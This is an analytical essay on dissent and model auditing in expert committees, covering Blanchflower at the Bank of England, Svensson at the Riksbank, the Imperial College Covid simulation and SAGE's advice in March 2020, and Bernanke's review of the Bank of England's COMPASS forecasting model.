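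Inflation had jumped to 3.8% in June, and members also knew from the Governor's advance figure, which was not yet public, that it had reached 4.4% in July. Most members feared that a rate cut would persuade firms and workers that the committee cared more about growth than about inflation. They thought the economy probably needed some spare capacity to bring inflation down.

Yet the central forecast, read literally, left room for a small cut, because it assumed a roughly flat interest rate and had inflation ending up slightly below target. The majority voted to hold because they thought inflation was more likely to exceed the forecast than to fall short of it. They therefore outvoted Blanchflower less because of the forecast than because of a fear about wages, which the forecast treated as a risk. He had good evidence on wages, since growth in the main earnings index had slowed to 3.2% by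 August, from 4.3% a year earlier.

Outsiders gave the majority little reason to reconsider. In its *June 2008 GDP Estimates*, the National Institute of Economic and Social Research (NIESR) thought it "most unlikely" that output would be lower in 2008 than in 2007 and saw no room for an interest rate cut. A shadow committee of economists at the IEA, a free-market think tank, also voted six to three against a cut (*SMPC Votes by Six Votes to Three Not to Cut Interest Rates*, 2008). A columnist for The Independent called the Bank's growth forecasts the glummest he had yet seen.

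In September Blanchflower voted alone for a half-point cut. In October the committee voted unanimously for a cut of that size, and by March 2009 the rate was 0.5%. He later blamed Mervyn King, then the governor, for imposing "group think" on the committee, according to The Independent's *'Iron-fisted' King failed to see coming recession*. The charge may be overstated, since Blanchflower had been on the losing side and King had himself been outvoted as recently as June 2007. But if members did soften their views to suit the governor, the votes would not show it.

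### Svensson and interest rates abroad

The Riksbank had a six-member Executive Board, and since 2007 it had published a forecast of its policy rate, the repo rate, over the next three years. Members voted on both this forecast and the current rate, so they could dissent from either.

Before each meeting, staff used a model of the Swedish economy to find a path for the repo rate that would bring inflation close to 2% in about two years. Svensson, who had joined the board in 2007, was an academic known for his work on how central banks should use such forecasts, and he could follow every step of the staff's work.

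Sweden's GDP fell by 6% in the year to the third quarter of 2009 and then rebounded unusually fast. The board started raising the repo rate from 0.25% in the summer of 2010. The *Review of the Riksbank's Monetary Policy 2010-2015* (2015) gives the votes at two meetings. The American economist Marvin Goodfriend and Mervyn King wrote it for the Swedish parliament and presented it in January 2016.

| | Rate, July 2010 | Three years ahead | Rate, September 2010 | Three years ahead |
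|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.5% | 3.8% | 0.75% | 3.8% |
| Karolina Ekholm | 0.25%, rising in September | 3.8% | 0.75% | 2.8% |
| Svensson | 0.25% | 3.8%, more gradually | 0.5% | 1.75% |

In July, financial markets implied a rate of only 2.25% three years ahead. The actual repo rate three years later was 1%. Every path was too high, but Svensson's September path was the closest.

Svensson and Ekholm's most important objection was that the Riksbank assumed foreign central banks would raise interest rates much faster than futures markets expected. When foreign rates rise, investors want foreign assets, the krona weakens, and Swedes pay more for imports. By the textbook formula, a foreign rate one percentage point higher for one year makes the krona about 1% weaker. If the gap between the Riksbank's assumption and market expectations averaged one point over two years, the forecast would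 show the krona about 2% weaker than market prices implied. It would also show higher inflation, which would be a reason for a higher repo rate.

A central bank that raises its rate to 3.8% while others stay near zero can expect its currency to strengthen and inflation to fall. The assumption that foreign rates would rise too also kept this effect out of the Riksbank's forecast. If the model had used the market's path for foreign rates and the same repo path, the inflation forecast would have been lower. Goodfriend and King found that the minority raised the problem several times but had little effect on the method.

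Market prices can also mislead. Taylor later complained that the MPC had taken the market's interest-rate path too literally. But the Riksbank consistently overestimated foreign policy rates from 2009 onwards, and it could have seen this pattern in its own past forecasts.

### The alternative paths

Svensson also used the model to argue for a different policy. He took several possible paths for the repo rate and compared the forecasts of inflation and unemployment that each produced. One can score a path by the average squared gap between forecast and goal:

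gap = average of (forecast − goal)²

The goals are 2% inflation and the lowest unemployment rate the economy can sustain. If a lower interest-rate path moves one closer to its goal and the other further away, members have to decide which matters more. Svensson argued in *Monetary policy and employment* that a significantly lower rate and rate path would bring both closer to their goals, which would leave no trade-off.

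The repo rate reached 2% in July 2011. Inflation on the board's most closely watched measure, CPIF (consumer prices with mortgage rates held constant), fell from close to 2% in 2010 to about 1% in 2012 and 2013 and about 0.5% in 2014. Unemployment was still around 8% in 2013. These outcomes were in the direction Svensson had warned of, but they don't prove that his rate path would have produced the figures in his simulations.

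Comparing the Riksbank's forecasts with those of other forecasters would have given the board less warning than examining the inputs did. Goodfriend and King found that for 2007–14 the Riksbank's forecasts of Swedish GDP were the most accurate in the group they compared, and its CPIF forecasts were nearly the most accurate. The CPIF forecasts were also among the most biased upwards, but a member shown only the accuracy ranking could reasonably have concluded that the forecast was fine.

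### Household debt

The majority had a reason for higher rates that was largely absent from the model. Swedish house prices and household debt were rising, and the majority feared that cheap credit would end in a crash. Sweden had been through a banking collapse in the early 1990s. Nobody else seemed ready to act, because the government did not decide until 2013 which authority was responsible for financial stability.

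This argument is serious because a rate slightly too high for the inflation target might be justified if it makes a financial crisis less likely, and the Fed's experience had recently shown what a model without banks can miss. But the Swedish majority never quantified the argument. Goodfriend and King found no evidence from the Riksbank on how much a higher rate would reduce the danger or how much it would lower employment and inflation. The law also gave the bank no formal role in financial stability of this kind.

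It would have been awkward, then, for the majority to publish a forecast with inflation staying below target and still raise the rate. Goodfriend and King suspected that members went along with an optimistic inflation forecast because it suited the rate they wanted, even if they had little faith in the forecast. In his *Response to Goodfriend and King's review of Riksbank monetary policy 2010-2015*, Svensson accuses the majority of deliberately using over-optimistic forecasts. Goodfriend and King are more cautious about motive, and the published minutes can't establish what the members intended.

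If the suspicion is right, Svensson's audit got so little response because he was correcting an input to a number that his colleagues had not used to reach their decision.

### The Goodfriend–King verdict

In their review, Goodfriend and King sided with the majority on 2010 and 2011. They thought it sensible, given what the board knew, to start raising a crisis-level interest rate during such a strong recovery. They also considered the disagreement small. The dissenters never voted for a current rate more than a quarter of a point below the majority's, and Svensson went from voting for 0.25% to voting for 1.25% a year later.

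For the later years, they side mostly with the dissenters. The Riksbank was slow to recognise the trouble in the euro area, which was the largest source of forecast error, and slow to cut interest rates, especially in 2013. They criticise the foreign-rate assumption and recommend that the bank explain the basis for such assumptions in more detail.

They also criticise both sides for trusting the model. In the model, everyone believed the Riksbank would hit its target, so forecast inflation always returned to 2%. Svensson disputed the model's inputs but accepted most of its structure. His simulations also assumed that the public believed the published repo path, but markets plainly did not. When the Riksbank raised its rate in July 2011, market rates for the next year or so fell by almost half a percentage point. If investors already expected much lower rates than the Riksbank had announced,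 announcing lower ones would have stimulated the economy less than the simulations implied. Ekholm was the only member who consistently allowed for this.

Svensson denies that his votes for moderately lower rates in 2010–11 amounted to broad acceptance of the tightening. Equitable Growth's *Must-read*, a commentary on the dispute, asks whether he meant those votes to show the direction rates should move or the level he thought best. Goodfriend and King had already argued that a member who thinks policy is far off course must vote for the rate he believes in.

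The two meetings of 2010 partly show how far Svensson disagreed with the majority. In July his interest-rate path ended at the same 3.8% as the majority's, so they disagreed about speed. By September his path ended two points lower. From then on a large difference was on record, even though his vote on the current rate was only a quarter of a point from the majority's. It is also unclear how far Blanchflower disagreed, because he called for aggressive cuts in April 2008 and then voted for a quarter-point cut four times.

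King was an odd choice of reviewer because he had led the majority that outvoted Blanchflower. The Riksbank welcomed the review as mainly positive.

### What each kind of dissent could do

Blanchflower's evidence, which included American house prices and British order books, was strong because it did not depend on the equations in the Bank's model. But it did not identify a specific error in the forecast for his colleagues to correct. They could agree that the surveys looked bad and still think the forecast already took account of them.

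Svensson's objection was far more specific than Blanchflower's. Staff could have replaced the foreign-rate path and rerun the model to show the board what changed. But because Svensson worked within the model, he shared its errors, including the assumption that inflation would return to target. That may be partly why even his path was too high.

Neither Blanchflower nor Svensson persuaded a majority at the time. The MPC adopted Blanchflower's view within two months, after a financial collapse, but the Riksbank took years to adopt Svensson's. He left the board in May 2013, and in 2014 a majority voted for a large cut against the governor's wishes. By 2015 the repo rate was −0.35%. A devil's advocate, human or AI, can supply a committee with objections like these, but both committees had already heard them from a voting member.

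### Dissents that proved wrong

Blanchflower and Svensson seem prescient in hindsight because the economy went the way they expected. At the August 2008 MPC meeting where Blanchflower dissented, Besley also dissented because he wanted to raise the rate, on the eve of the deepest recession in decades. Like Blanchflower, he was an independent expert who thought his colleagues had misjudged the risks. The other seven members had no record of outcomes they could use to decide which of the two to follow.

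Svensson's own record in 2008 is awkward because he did not object when the Riksbank raised its rate to 4.75% on 4 September, eleven days before Lehman failed. The board split evenly, and the governor, Stefan Ingves, cast the deciding vote. The Local's *Riksbank was split over rate hike* (2008) names Lars Nyberg, Irma Rosenberg and Barbro Wickman-Parak as the three who objected.

Andrew Sentance, who had voted with the majority against Blanchflower, later dissented alone in the other direction, for higher rates. In August 2010 he called for a quarter-point rise for the third time and lost eight to one, according to City AM's *Lone hawk at MPC calls for a rise in rates*. He was arguably right about the next year of inflation, which climbed to 5.2% in September 2011. But it fell back to 2% by the end of 2013 with the rate still at 0.5%, which suggests the rise he wanted was unnecessary.

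Blanchflower's method did less well the next time he used it for a major forecast. In April 2022, he and Richard Murphy argued in Tax Research UK's *Is the Bank of England at risk of missing a major downturn again* that raising interest rates was the wrong response to rising inflation. They considered a recession almost certain, but Britain avoided one that year, and inflation rose to 11.1%.

### Disagreement that stays out of the vote

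Dissenting votes greatly understate how often FOMC members disagree. For *The FOMC: Preferences, Voting, and Consensus* (2005), Ellen Meade examined transcripts from 1989 to 1997. Members voiced disagreement with the proposed rate about 30% of the time in discussion, but cast only about 7.5% of their votes against the decision.

Publishing a committee's debates can change what its members say. FOMC staff taped meetings to help them write the minutes, and until 1993 most members thought that no verbatim record survived. In autumn 1993, under pressure from Congress, the Fed disclosed that it had kept transcripts and agreed to publish them. In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), Meade and David Stasavage compared meetings before and after the change and found that members became less willing to voice disagreement with the chair, Alan Greenspan.

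In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat studied the same change using software that sorts speech into topics. They compared newcomers with long-serving members, expecting newcomers to react more strongly because they have more of a reputation to make. Newcomers came better prepared, covering more topics and citing more figures, but joined less in the back-and-forth over policy. The economists judged the net effect beneficial because newcomers had more influence on what the committee discussed afterwards.

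The two studies are compatible. A member who knows that outsiders will read the transcript has reason to study the staff forecast more carefully, but also reason not to wonder aloud whether it may be wrong. Unlike a simple before-and-after comparison, comparing newcomers with veterans helps to separate the effects of the reform from those of other changes at the time, such as Greenspan's growing authority.

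More recent work tries to recover the missing disagreement from the published minutes. Ortiz and Rodrigo (2026), in *Reading the Room with AI*, tested whether an index of disagreement improved forecasts of US growth over the following year. Other researchers had trained the index on the language of formal dissents and then applied it to the rest of the discussion. The forecasts gave a range of outcomes, and the benchmark already used 123 economic and financial series. Adding the index reduced the forecast error by 4.1% overall and by 5.6% in the middle of the range, over 70 quarters from the end of 2008 to early 2026. The committee's own statement of the balance of risks did not improve the forecasts.

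Surprisingly, growth tended to come in higher than the public data implied when members disagreed a lot without voting against the decision. The index also did little to improve forecasts of the very worst outcomes, so it would give poor warning of another crisis like 2008. Ortiz and Rodrigo fixed their main tests before running any forecasts, which makes a chance result less likely. But scores computed from transcripts of what members said did not improve the forecasts over the 41 quarters they cover, which makes it harder to be sure what the index measures. Ortiz and Rodrigo also found that the 1993 reform halved the disagreement recorded in the minutes.

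A vote can also hide the reasons behind it. In *Narratives under the microscope* (2026), Gorduza, Silva Paranhos and Yotzov used a language model to score 258 statements by MPC members from 2015 to 2017. The scores ranged from −5 to +5 and measured each speaker's view of inflation relative to target and of growth relative to potential. Both scores helped to predict votes for a higher rate, but only the growth score explained votes for a cut. Members with different concerns could therefore cast the same vote, and the public could not learn their reasons from the transcripts until eight years later.

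Doubts that members don't enter as formal reservations are not always better than the forecast either. At the Riksbank in September 2019, one member doubted the forecast that the repo rate would rise around the turn of the year but did not enter a formal reservation, according to the Riksbank's *Minutes of the monetary policy meeting held on 4 September 2019* (2019). The board raised the rate that December. Late in 2021 another member, Per Jansson, questioned an upward revision to the rate path because he felt "so convinced" that the rise in inflation would be temporary, but he did not enter a reservation either, as MNI's *Minutes* reported. An independent evaluation of 2022, summarised in Stockholm University's *Report on the Swedish national bank (Riksbanken)*, found the Riksbank's inflation forecasts substandard and concluded that it should have raised the rate in February 2022. The error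 would probably have been larger if the board had given Jansson's doubt more weight.

Some disagreement ends before the recorded meeting starts. Goodfriend and King complained that the Riksbank's formal meeting essentially ratified a forecast the board had settled weeks earlier, and they recommended publishing minutes of the earlier meetings too. The bank still works in stages. Before its September 2025 decision, the board discussed the material on three days and reviewed the draft report at a fourth meeting. Staff then presented a proposal that they judged would win a majority, according to the Riksbank's *Minutes of the monetary policy meeting on 22 September 2025* (2025). Only the first three quarters of the rate path now represent the board's own best assessment, and the rest comes from staff models, according to MNI's *Riksbank Review* (2025). Those models would therefore now produce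 the three-year endpoint that Svensson and the majority disputed in 2010.

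## Britain's Covid advisers and an unpublished simulation code, March 2020

The scientists who advised the British government on Covid in March 2020 could not work through every step of their best-known model, the way Svensson could with the Riksbank's forecast before he voted against it. The model's owners at Imperial College London had not released the code. On 16 March the Imperial team published a report projecting about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if nobody did anything to slow the virus. That evening the prime minister, Boris Johnson, asked the public to avoid all non-essential contact, and a week later he announced a national lockdown.

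### How the simulation worked

The team used an individual-based simulation, a program that follows millions of imaginary people one by one instead of solving a few equations for the whole population. Neil Ferguson, who led the team, had developed it with others in the 2000s to plan for an influenza pandemic. Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues adapted it to the new virus for *Report 9* (2020).

The program first creates a simulated British population, spread across the map according to population density. It groups people into households that match the census and assigns them to schools and workplaces using data on class sizes, firm sizes and commuting distances. It then introduces infections from early January, with the number doubling every five days. The team chose the rate of introduction so that simulated deaths matched actual deaths up to 14 March.

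About a third of infections happen at home, a third at school or work, and a third elsewhere in the community. The speed of the epidemic depends on R0, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. The team set R0 at 2.4, based on the epidemic's early growth in Wuhan, and also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6. People who recover are immune, at least for a while.

Next the program works out the demand for hospital beds. On average 4.4% of infected people go to hospital, 30% of those need critical care, and half of the critical cases die. Some patients outside critical care die too, which brings deaths to 0.9% of all infections.

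Finally, the team switches on policies, which change how often people meet. Social distancing by everyone, for instance, removes 75% of contacts outside home, school and work and 25% of contacts at work, but adds 25% to contacts at home. The team had little evidence for such numbers. *Potential effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions on a COVID-19 epidemic*, its late February paper for the government's scientific advisers, says that except for school closures, the team had no reliable estimates of what these policies do, even for influenza, so it had picked plausible values.

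### Mitigation and suppression

Ferguson and colleagues compared mitigation, which slows the epidemic without stopping it, with suppression, which pushes the number of people each case infects below 1 so that the epidemic shrinks. The best mitigation package isolated the sick, quarantined their households and kept the over-70s away from other people for a few months. In the simulation, it halved deaths to about 250,000 and cut peak demand for critical care beds by two-thirds, but the peak was still at least eight times what hospitals could supply.

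Suppression did far better if the government kept measures in force most of the time until a vaccine arrived, perhaps 18 months or more later. In these runs, distancing and school closures began when the weekly number of new Covid patients in intensive care passed a set threshold, and stopped when it fell to a quarter of that threshold. The table shows projected deaths in Great Britain over two years.

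| R0 | No measures | Isolation, quarantine and general distancing (trigger 60) | The same plus school closures (trigger 60) | The same plus school closures (trigger 400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 410,000 | 47,000 | 5,600 | 26,000 |
| 2.2 | 460,000 | 62,000 | 6,900 | 31,000 |
| 2.4 | 510,000 | 85,000 | 8,700 | 39,000 |
| 2.6 | 550,000 | 110,000 | 12,000 | 48,000 |

Without measures, the highest projection is only about a third above the lowest. With all four measures, the projections vary with how contagious the virus is and how soon the government acts, and the highest is more than eight times the lowest.

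Surprisingly, adding school closures to the best mitigation package lowered the share of deaths prevented from 49% to 29%, because fewer people had become immune by the time the measures ended, and a second wave followed. Anyone could see this result in the published tables without access to the code.

### The route to ministers

The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) gives ministers a single consensus view of the science. Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, co-chaired it, according to the second report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025). Modelling reached SAGE through a subgroup of academics called SPI-M-O, the emergency form of SPI-M, a standing committee on influenza modelling. One SAGE participant told the inquiry that SPI-M-O had often settled the consensus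 on modelling before SAGE discussed it (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2023). Two groups of scientists had usually discussed a model and merged it with others before ministers heard about it.

On Friday 13 March, SAGE learned that its modellers had been working with data five to seven days old, so Britain had more cases than SAGE had thought. *SAGE 15 minutes* (2020) record concern that isolating households and protecting the elderly would not reduce the demand on hospitals enough. SAGE asked SPI-M to look for stronger measures and asked the NHS how many critical care patients it could treat.

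SPI-M-O replied on Monday with a five-paragraph statement, *Consensus view on behavioural and social interventions* (2020). The modellers thought the planned measures were "very unlikely" to keep critical care from being overwhelmed, and that it was "unclear" whether adding general social distancing would bring the reproduction number below 1. They thought adding school closures as well would probably control the epidemic, and agreed that the government should do this as soon as practical.

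SAGE met the same day, a day earlier than planned. It changed its advice to call for more social distancing as soon as possible, according to the minutes, *Sixteenth SAGE meeting on Wuhan Coronavirus (Covid-19), 16th March 2020* (2020). But it still considered school closures one of the less effective single measures and asked for more modelling. Johnson's announcement that evening therefore contained the combination of measures whose effect SPI-M-O had called unclear, without the school closures it had recommended adding. Two days later, SAGE advised closing schools.

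### What advisers could check at the time

An adviser could check the headline number with a pencil. In the simplest textbook model, the share z of a population that an uncontrolled epidemic eventually infects satisfies

z = 1 − e^(−R0·z)

With R0 at 2.4, z is about 0.88. If 88% of the simulation's 64.4 million people in Great Britain caught the virus and 0.9% of those died, there would be about 510,000 deaths. The exact match is a coincidence, because only 81% were infected in the simulation, but the calculation shows that the half-million figure did not depend on anything hidden in the code. It depended heavily on the fatality rate, which the team thought could be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.4%. Scaling the deaths to those rates gives a range of roughly 230,000 to 790,000.

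The effects of particular policies were much harder to check by hand, so for those SAGE relied on other modelling groups. In May, SPI-M-O's *Planning and reasonable worst case scenarios* listed four groups working in parallel: Imperial, the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine (LSHTM), Warwick, and a joint team from Bristol and Exeter. A serious bug in one team's code would probably have made its results stand out.

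But these groups, like the American forecasters of 2007, had a lot in common. Ellen Brooks Pollock, one of the modellers, told MPs in evidence published by the UK Parliament that the vast majority of disease models rest on the same basic assumptions. At a meeting on 26 February, the groups also agreed to standardise growth rates and use a single profile, "Imperial 2.4", according to the minutes (SPI-M-O, 2020). This was sensible if the aim was to compare policies, because two models might otherwise disagree merely because one assumed a faster epidemic. But it also meant that agreement between the groups was no evidence that the growth rate was right.

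On 16 March SAGE thought that cases might be doubling every five to six days, but they were doubling faster. Ferguson later told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that the true doubling time was between 3.7 and 4.2 days, which he said was within the range his report had explored. Over two weeks, cases grow about sixfold if they double every five and a half days and about elevenfold if they double every four. *SAGE 18 minutes* (2020) record on 23 March that the reproduction number looked higher than expected. Two days later SPI-M-O (2020) adopted a worst case with an R0 of 2.8 and a doubling time of 3.3 days. Faster hospital data might have revealed the error, but better access to Imperial's code would not have.

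Insisting on independent estimates also took time. Ferguson complained that although Imperial published its first estimate of the fatality rate on 11 February, SPI-M-O did not include one in its consensus statement until after 1 March because it wanted comparable figures from several groups.

### How much did the report change policy?

The BMJ reported the next day that the government's change of attitude had come after the Imperial study. The University of Cambridge says people have cited the model as one of the main reasons for lockdown. But an official note attached in June to the paper, *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (2020), describes it as one of four papers behind the SPI-M-O consensus and warns readers not to treat the results as a forecast. The government had an interest in spreading the responsibility, but the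 minutes broadly support the note's account, since SAGE had already doubted its plan on 13 March and asked for stronger options.

Other advisers had reached the same conclusion in a different way. Dominic Cummings, then Johnson's chief adviser, told MPs in 2021 that he had warned the prime minister on 14 March 2020 that the existing plan would overwhelm the NHS.

Imperial's own results were not entirely new either, since *NPIs summary* (2020), dated 2 March, already contained the team's estimates of what various policies would do. Ferguson and colleagues explain in the report that they had ruled out mitigation only "in the last few days", because reports from Italy and British hospitals had doubled the expected demand for intensive care and the NHS had become more certain about how many beds it could provide.

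The second reason seems more important. With the old estimate of demand, even the best mitigation package would have needed at least four times as many beds as existed, rather than eight. The modellers could have ruled that package out earlier if somebody had given them a firm number of beds. SAGE was still asking for that number on 13 March, and by the 16th its minutes describe the figures as "now clear".

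The report probably mattered most in public. It gave the government a number it could use to explain a sudden change of course, and it gave other countries a reason to act. Within the advisory system, its results were one of several inputs, though an influential one because Ferguson sat on SAGE.

### Running the code again

Scientists soon asked to see the program. On 22 March Ferguson wrote on Twitter that it was thousands of lines of undocumented code, which he had written more than 13 years earlier. Software engineers, including some from Microsoft, helped the team tidy and partly rewrite it, and Imperial released the new version, CovidSim, in late April.

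Programmers were scathing about the code. A pseudonymous engineer pointed out on the website Lockdown Sceptics that the program could give different answers when run twice with the same random seed, the number that fixes its sequence of random draws. This is a fault because testers can't easily tell whether the difference comes from a bug or from chance. The modellers replied that such differences mattered little because they ran the program many times and averaged the results. That is a good answer about random noise, but averaging doesn't remove a bug that biases every run in the same direction.

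Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, then tested whether the code produced the published numbers. He ran CODECHECK, a project that independently reruns the code behind scientific papers. With help from Kacper Kornet, he reran all the simulations on a high-performance computer in the university's applied mathematics department. He certified on 29 May that he had reproduced the report's results, according to Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results*. Physicists in Edinburgh published a second reproduction in June, *Reproducing the long term predictions from Imperial College CovidSim Report 9* (Rice, Wynne and colleagues, 2020).

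These checks ruled out the worst suspicion, that the published tables were an accident of bad code. But Eglen used the rewritten program, so he did not directly test the version Imperial had run in March, and his rerun would not have revealed a mistake carried over from the old program. He also did not review the epidemiology. If the R0 used in March was wrong, a faithful rerun would have repeated the error and produced the same tables.

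In The BMJ that October, the Edinburgh physicists compared the model with what had happened since and found that it would have forecast the first wave well with an R0 of about 3.5, well above the highest value in the March report. So the much-criticised code worked reasonably well, and the bigger problem was an input published in the report.

Reproduction was also possible much sooner. Eglen had checked LSHTM's rival model by 9 April (*CODECHECK certificate 2020-008*, 2020), seven weeks before he certified Imperial's. The analysis took him several days but was otherwise mostly straightforward. SAGE did not have that long between Friday and Monday, but it had been considering the Imperial model's results since February.

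### Small changes to the inputs

Critics also objected that the team had tried too few alternative inputs. *How Good is the Science That Informs Government Policy* makes the general case for testing alternative inputs. Ferguson and colleagues had varied R0, the fatality rate and the triggers, but the program had hundreds of other settings.

Wouter Edeling and co-authors did this more thoroughly in *The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code* (2021). CovidSim has 940 input parameters. The team identified the ones that were uncertain and seemed to matter, varied them together across thousands of runs on supercomputers, and calculated how much of the variation in projected deaths came from each. The output was most sensitive to 19 parameters, and most of the variation came from three: the time between infection and becoming infectious, the delay before sick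 people isolate, and how well social distancing works.

The program magnified uncertainty in these inputs by up to 300%, so if the inputs were uncertain by 10%, projected deaths could be uncertain by roughly 30%. This happens because infections multiply. If a slightly less effective policy lets each case infect slightly more people, the difference is large after ten rounds of infection. Edeling and co-authors also found that the model fitted the actual course of deaths poorly even after they allowed for uncertain inputs, so they concluded that its structure and scenarios needed scrutiny too.

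The harm from relying on code that advisers could not audit depends on what the government wanted to know. Nobody should have relied on Imperial's figure of 8,700 deaths, or any other single projection under suppression. It was much safer to use the model to choose between mitigation and suppression, because that choice depended on whether hospitals would be overwhelmed, and projected demand under mitigation was eight times their capacity. Report 9 had found that varying R0 and the fatality rate hardly changed the ranking of policies. The case for suppression could therefore hold even if the projected death tolls were badly wrong, but the case for any particular reopening date could not.

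### What the Covid Inquiry found

The Inquiry's harshest criticism of groupthink concerns the years before the pandemic. In its first report, in July 2024, it found that advisers had too little freedom to dissent and faced too little challenge from outside. It recommended that the government regularly use "red teams", groups of outsiders who try to find fault with a plan. In 2021, MPs had blamed groupthink for the early response itself. SAGE's defenders disagreed. According to a submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), debate and challenge within the group had made its advice as robust as the time and data allowed.

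A red team might have challenged SAGE's reasoning in the minutes of 13 March. The committee was unanimous that completely suppressing the virus would cause a second peak once countries relaxed their measures. That was a reasonable prediction, and Britain did have a second wave, but it was a weak argument against suppression because a delay gives hospitals time to prepare and scientists time to develop a vaccine. Checking the code would not have exposed this weakness. In February, Imperial's modellers had also warned that measures which were too effective would merely postpone infections. In March they again predicted a rebound, but concluded that the government should keep the measures going until a vaccine arrived.

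Hallett's second report, in November 2025, mainly criticised governments. According to North Edinburgh News' *COVID verdict*, it judged their response "too little, too late" and rejected the claim that the lockdown of 23 March was a mistake, since ministers had received clear and compelling advice to impose it. It also found that about 23,000 first-wave deaths were avoidable, according to Garden Court North Chambers' *Covid-19 Inquiry’s Module 2 Report finds “inexcusable” mistakes and delayed lockdown* (2025). That figure can only come from a model, because nobody can observe a lockdown that didn't happen. It matches a 2021 estimate by Edward Knock and colleagues, largely from Imperial, that locking down a week earlier would have reduced first-wave deaths in England from 48,600 to 25,600. The credible interval for the lower figure was 15,900 to 38,400, so the saving could have been much smaller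 or larger.

Hallett recommended recruiting experts to SAGE openly and including representatives of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Wider recruitment might have brought in someone to question the second-peak argument. It would have helped less with the late data and missing bed numbers, which were failures of the organisations supposed to supply them.

The Inquiry also found little evidence that decision-makers in any of the four nations had received substantive economic modelling, according to the extract in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025). An audit of Imperial's model could not have filled this gap. Ferguson and colleagues had stated plainly that they did not consider the economic consequences, and *Potential impact of behavioural and social interventions on an epidemic of Covid-19* (2020), a government paper of 9 March, included the same caveat. Ministers had detailed projections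 of deaths and hospital beds, but nothing comparable for lost schooling or jobs. By repeatedly claiming to be "following the science", they gave the public the impression that SAGE alone was deciding. Hallett wanted the government to publish its other technical advice on the same principles as its scientific advice. In its March 2026 response, the UK Government (2026) acknowledged a failure to turn scientific advice into coherent policy in a transparent way.

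## The Bank of England and the inflation of 2021–22

The Bank of England had years to examine its main forecasting model, COMPASS, compared with the weekend SAGE had to judge the Imperial model. By August 2021 Bank staff had used COMPASS for almost a decade and published its equations, and an outside expert had reviewed their forecasts. That month the MPC projected that inflation would peak at 4% at the end of 2021 and fall gradually towards 2% by the end of 2023. Instead it reached 11.1% in October 2022, the highest rate in about forty years.

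### How COMPASS works

The version of COMPASS that Bernanke examined used 18 observed data series, including GDP, inflation and wages. Households and firms in the model have rational expectations, which means they use all available information and make no errors they could have predicted. The model also assumes that wages and prices adjust slowly. Without that assumption, a change in interest rates would not affect output or jobs in the model.

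The model also includes a central bank that follows a fixed rule, raising its interest rate when inflation is above 2% or when the economy has little spare capacity. The model assumes everyone believes this will work, so long-run inflation expectations stay at 2% whatever happens. A jump in costs can push inflation up for a while, but inflation always returns to the target in the model, and Bernanke found that it tended to do so too fast.

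A stripped-down version, much simpler than the real equations, shows why the speed matters. Suppose that each quarter the gap between inflation and 2% shrinks to a fraction p of its previous size. After n quarters,

gap = starting gap × pⁿ

If inflation starts 8 points above target and p is 0.7, the gap is 1.9 points after one year and 0.5 after two. If p is 0.85, the gap is 4.2 points after one year and 2.2 after two. But if inflation starts only half a point above target, as it often did before 2020, the two forecasts never differ by more than about 0.15 points. Forecasters who have seen only small gaps therefore have little evidence about which value of p is right.

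COMPASS had no detailed financial or energy sector, so staff used other models to fill these gaps. *The BoE's forecasting platform* (Harrison, Monti and colleagues) describes a system with four parts: COMPASS, a suite of models to supply what it lacks and cross-check the forecast, a software toolkit for running projections, and a user interface.

### A new model that outsiders could not see

COMPASS became the Bank's main model with the *Inflation Report* of November 2011. It replaced the Bank of England Quarterly Model, which had been in use since 2003 and had replaced a looser model of the same general type as the Fed's FRB/US.

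For more than a year the Bank published almost nothing about its new forecasting model. In *Disengagement at the Bank of England* (2012), the Oxford economist Simon Wren-Lewis wrote that he could find only a footnote in a speech, with further details promised "in due course". He contrasted this with the years when the Treasury set interest rates and outsiders could run its model. One MP, Jeremy Bray, made full use of it. The Bank had at least launched its 2003 model at a conference, though academics there were frustrated by how little detail they got.

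Wren-Lewis was writing about a review by David Stockton, who had presented the Greenbook to the FOMC in 2007. The Bank's board, the Court, had asked him to examine the MPC's forecasting. He found that the committee had repeatedly overpredicted growth and underpredicted inflation. Its recent forecasts were noticeably worse than before the financial crisis and marginally worse than outsiders' forecasts, according to Central Banking's *Stockton review finds Bank of England's forecasting ability wanting*. He still judged the process and tools fundamentally sound.

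The Bank of England (2013) accepted most of his suggestions but turned down the ones that would have shown where members disagreed. It would not collect or publish individual members' forecasts, because it saw "considerable advantages" in a collective one and thought the differences between members were relatively small. For the same reason, it refused to publish a vote on the forecast. It also declined to produce a separate staff forecast, saying this might confuse the public.

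Making nine people argue until they agree on a number has some merit. But the refusals to publish a vote on the forecast meant that outsiders could not check whether the members' differences really were small. A published vote would have shown who doubted each projection and in which direction, and after a few years somebody could have compared those doubts with what happened. Without one, members still had no formal way to dissent from the forecast when inflation rose sharply.

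The Bank published a full description of COMPASS in May 2013, so a lack of disclosure can't explain its errors in 2021, just as it couldn't explain the Fed's in 2007.

### What Bernanke found

Bernanke spent three weeks at the Bank before its November 2023 decision, and he and his team conducted about 60 interviews. COMPASS was still officially the main model, but staff no longer used it to work out how interest rates or asset prices affect the economy, which is a large part of what a central bank needs a model for. They used a separate model of how households, companies and banks respond. Bernanke thought the most important remaining use of COMPASS might be to combine the output of other models with people's judgements and to make sure the accounts added up.

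By this stage, nobody could have audited the forecast just by reading the equations of COMPASS. Judgements that staff had built up over many rounds determined much more of the forecast than the equations did.

Bernanke considered judgement necessary because every model leaves things out, but he worried that it can hide a model's faults. Suppose an equation keeps forecasting pay growth of 3% when pay is growing by 4%. Staff add a percentage point by hand, the forecast looks sensible, and the next round starts from the adjusted figure, so nobody has to repair the equation. The adjustment also makes a lasting change in the economy harder to notice. He wanted staff to treat repeated adjustments as a sign of a problem and to meet committee members regularly to discuss whether the model needed to change.

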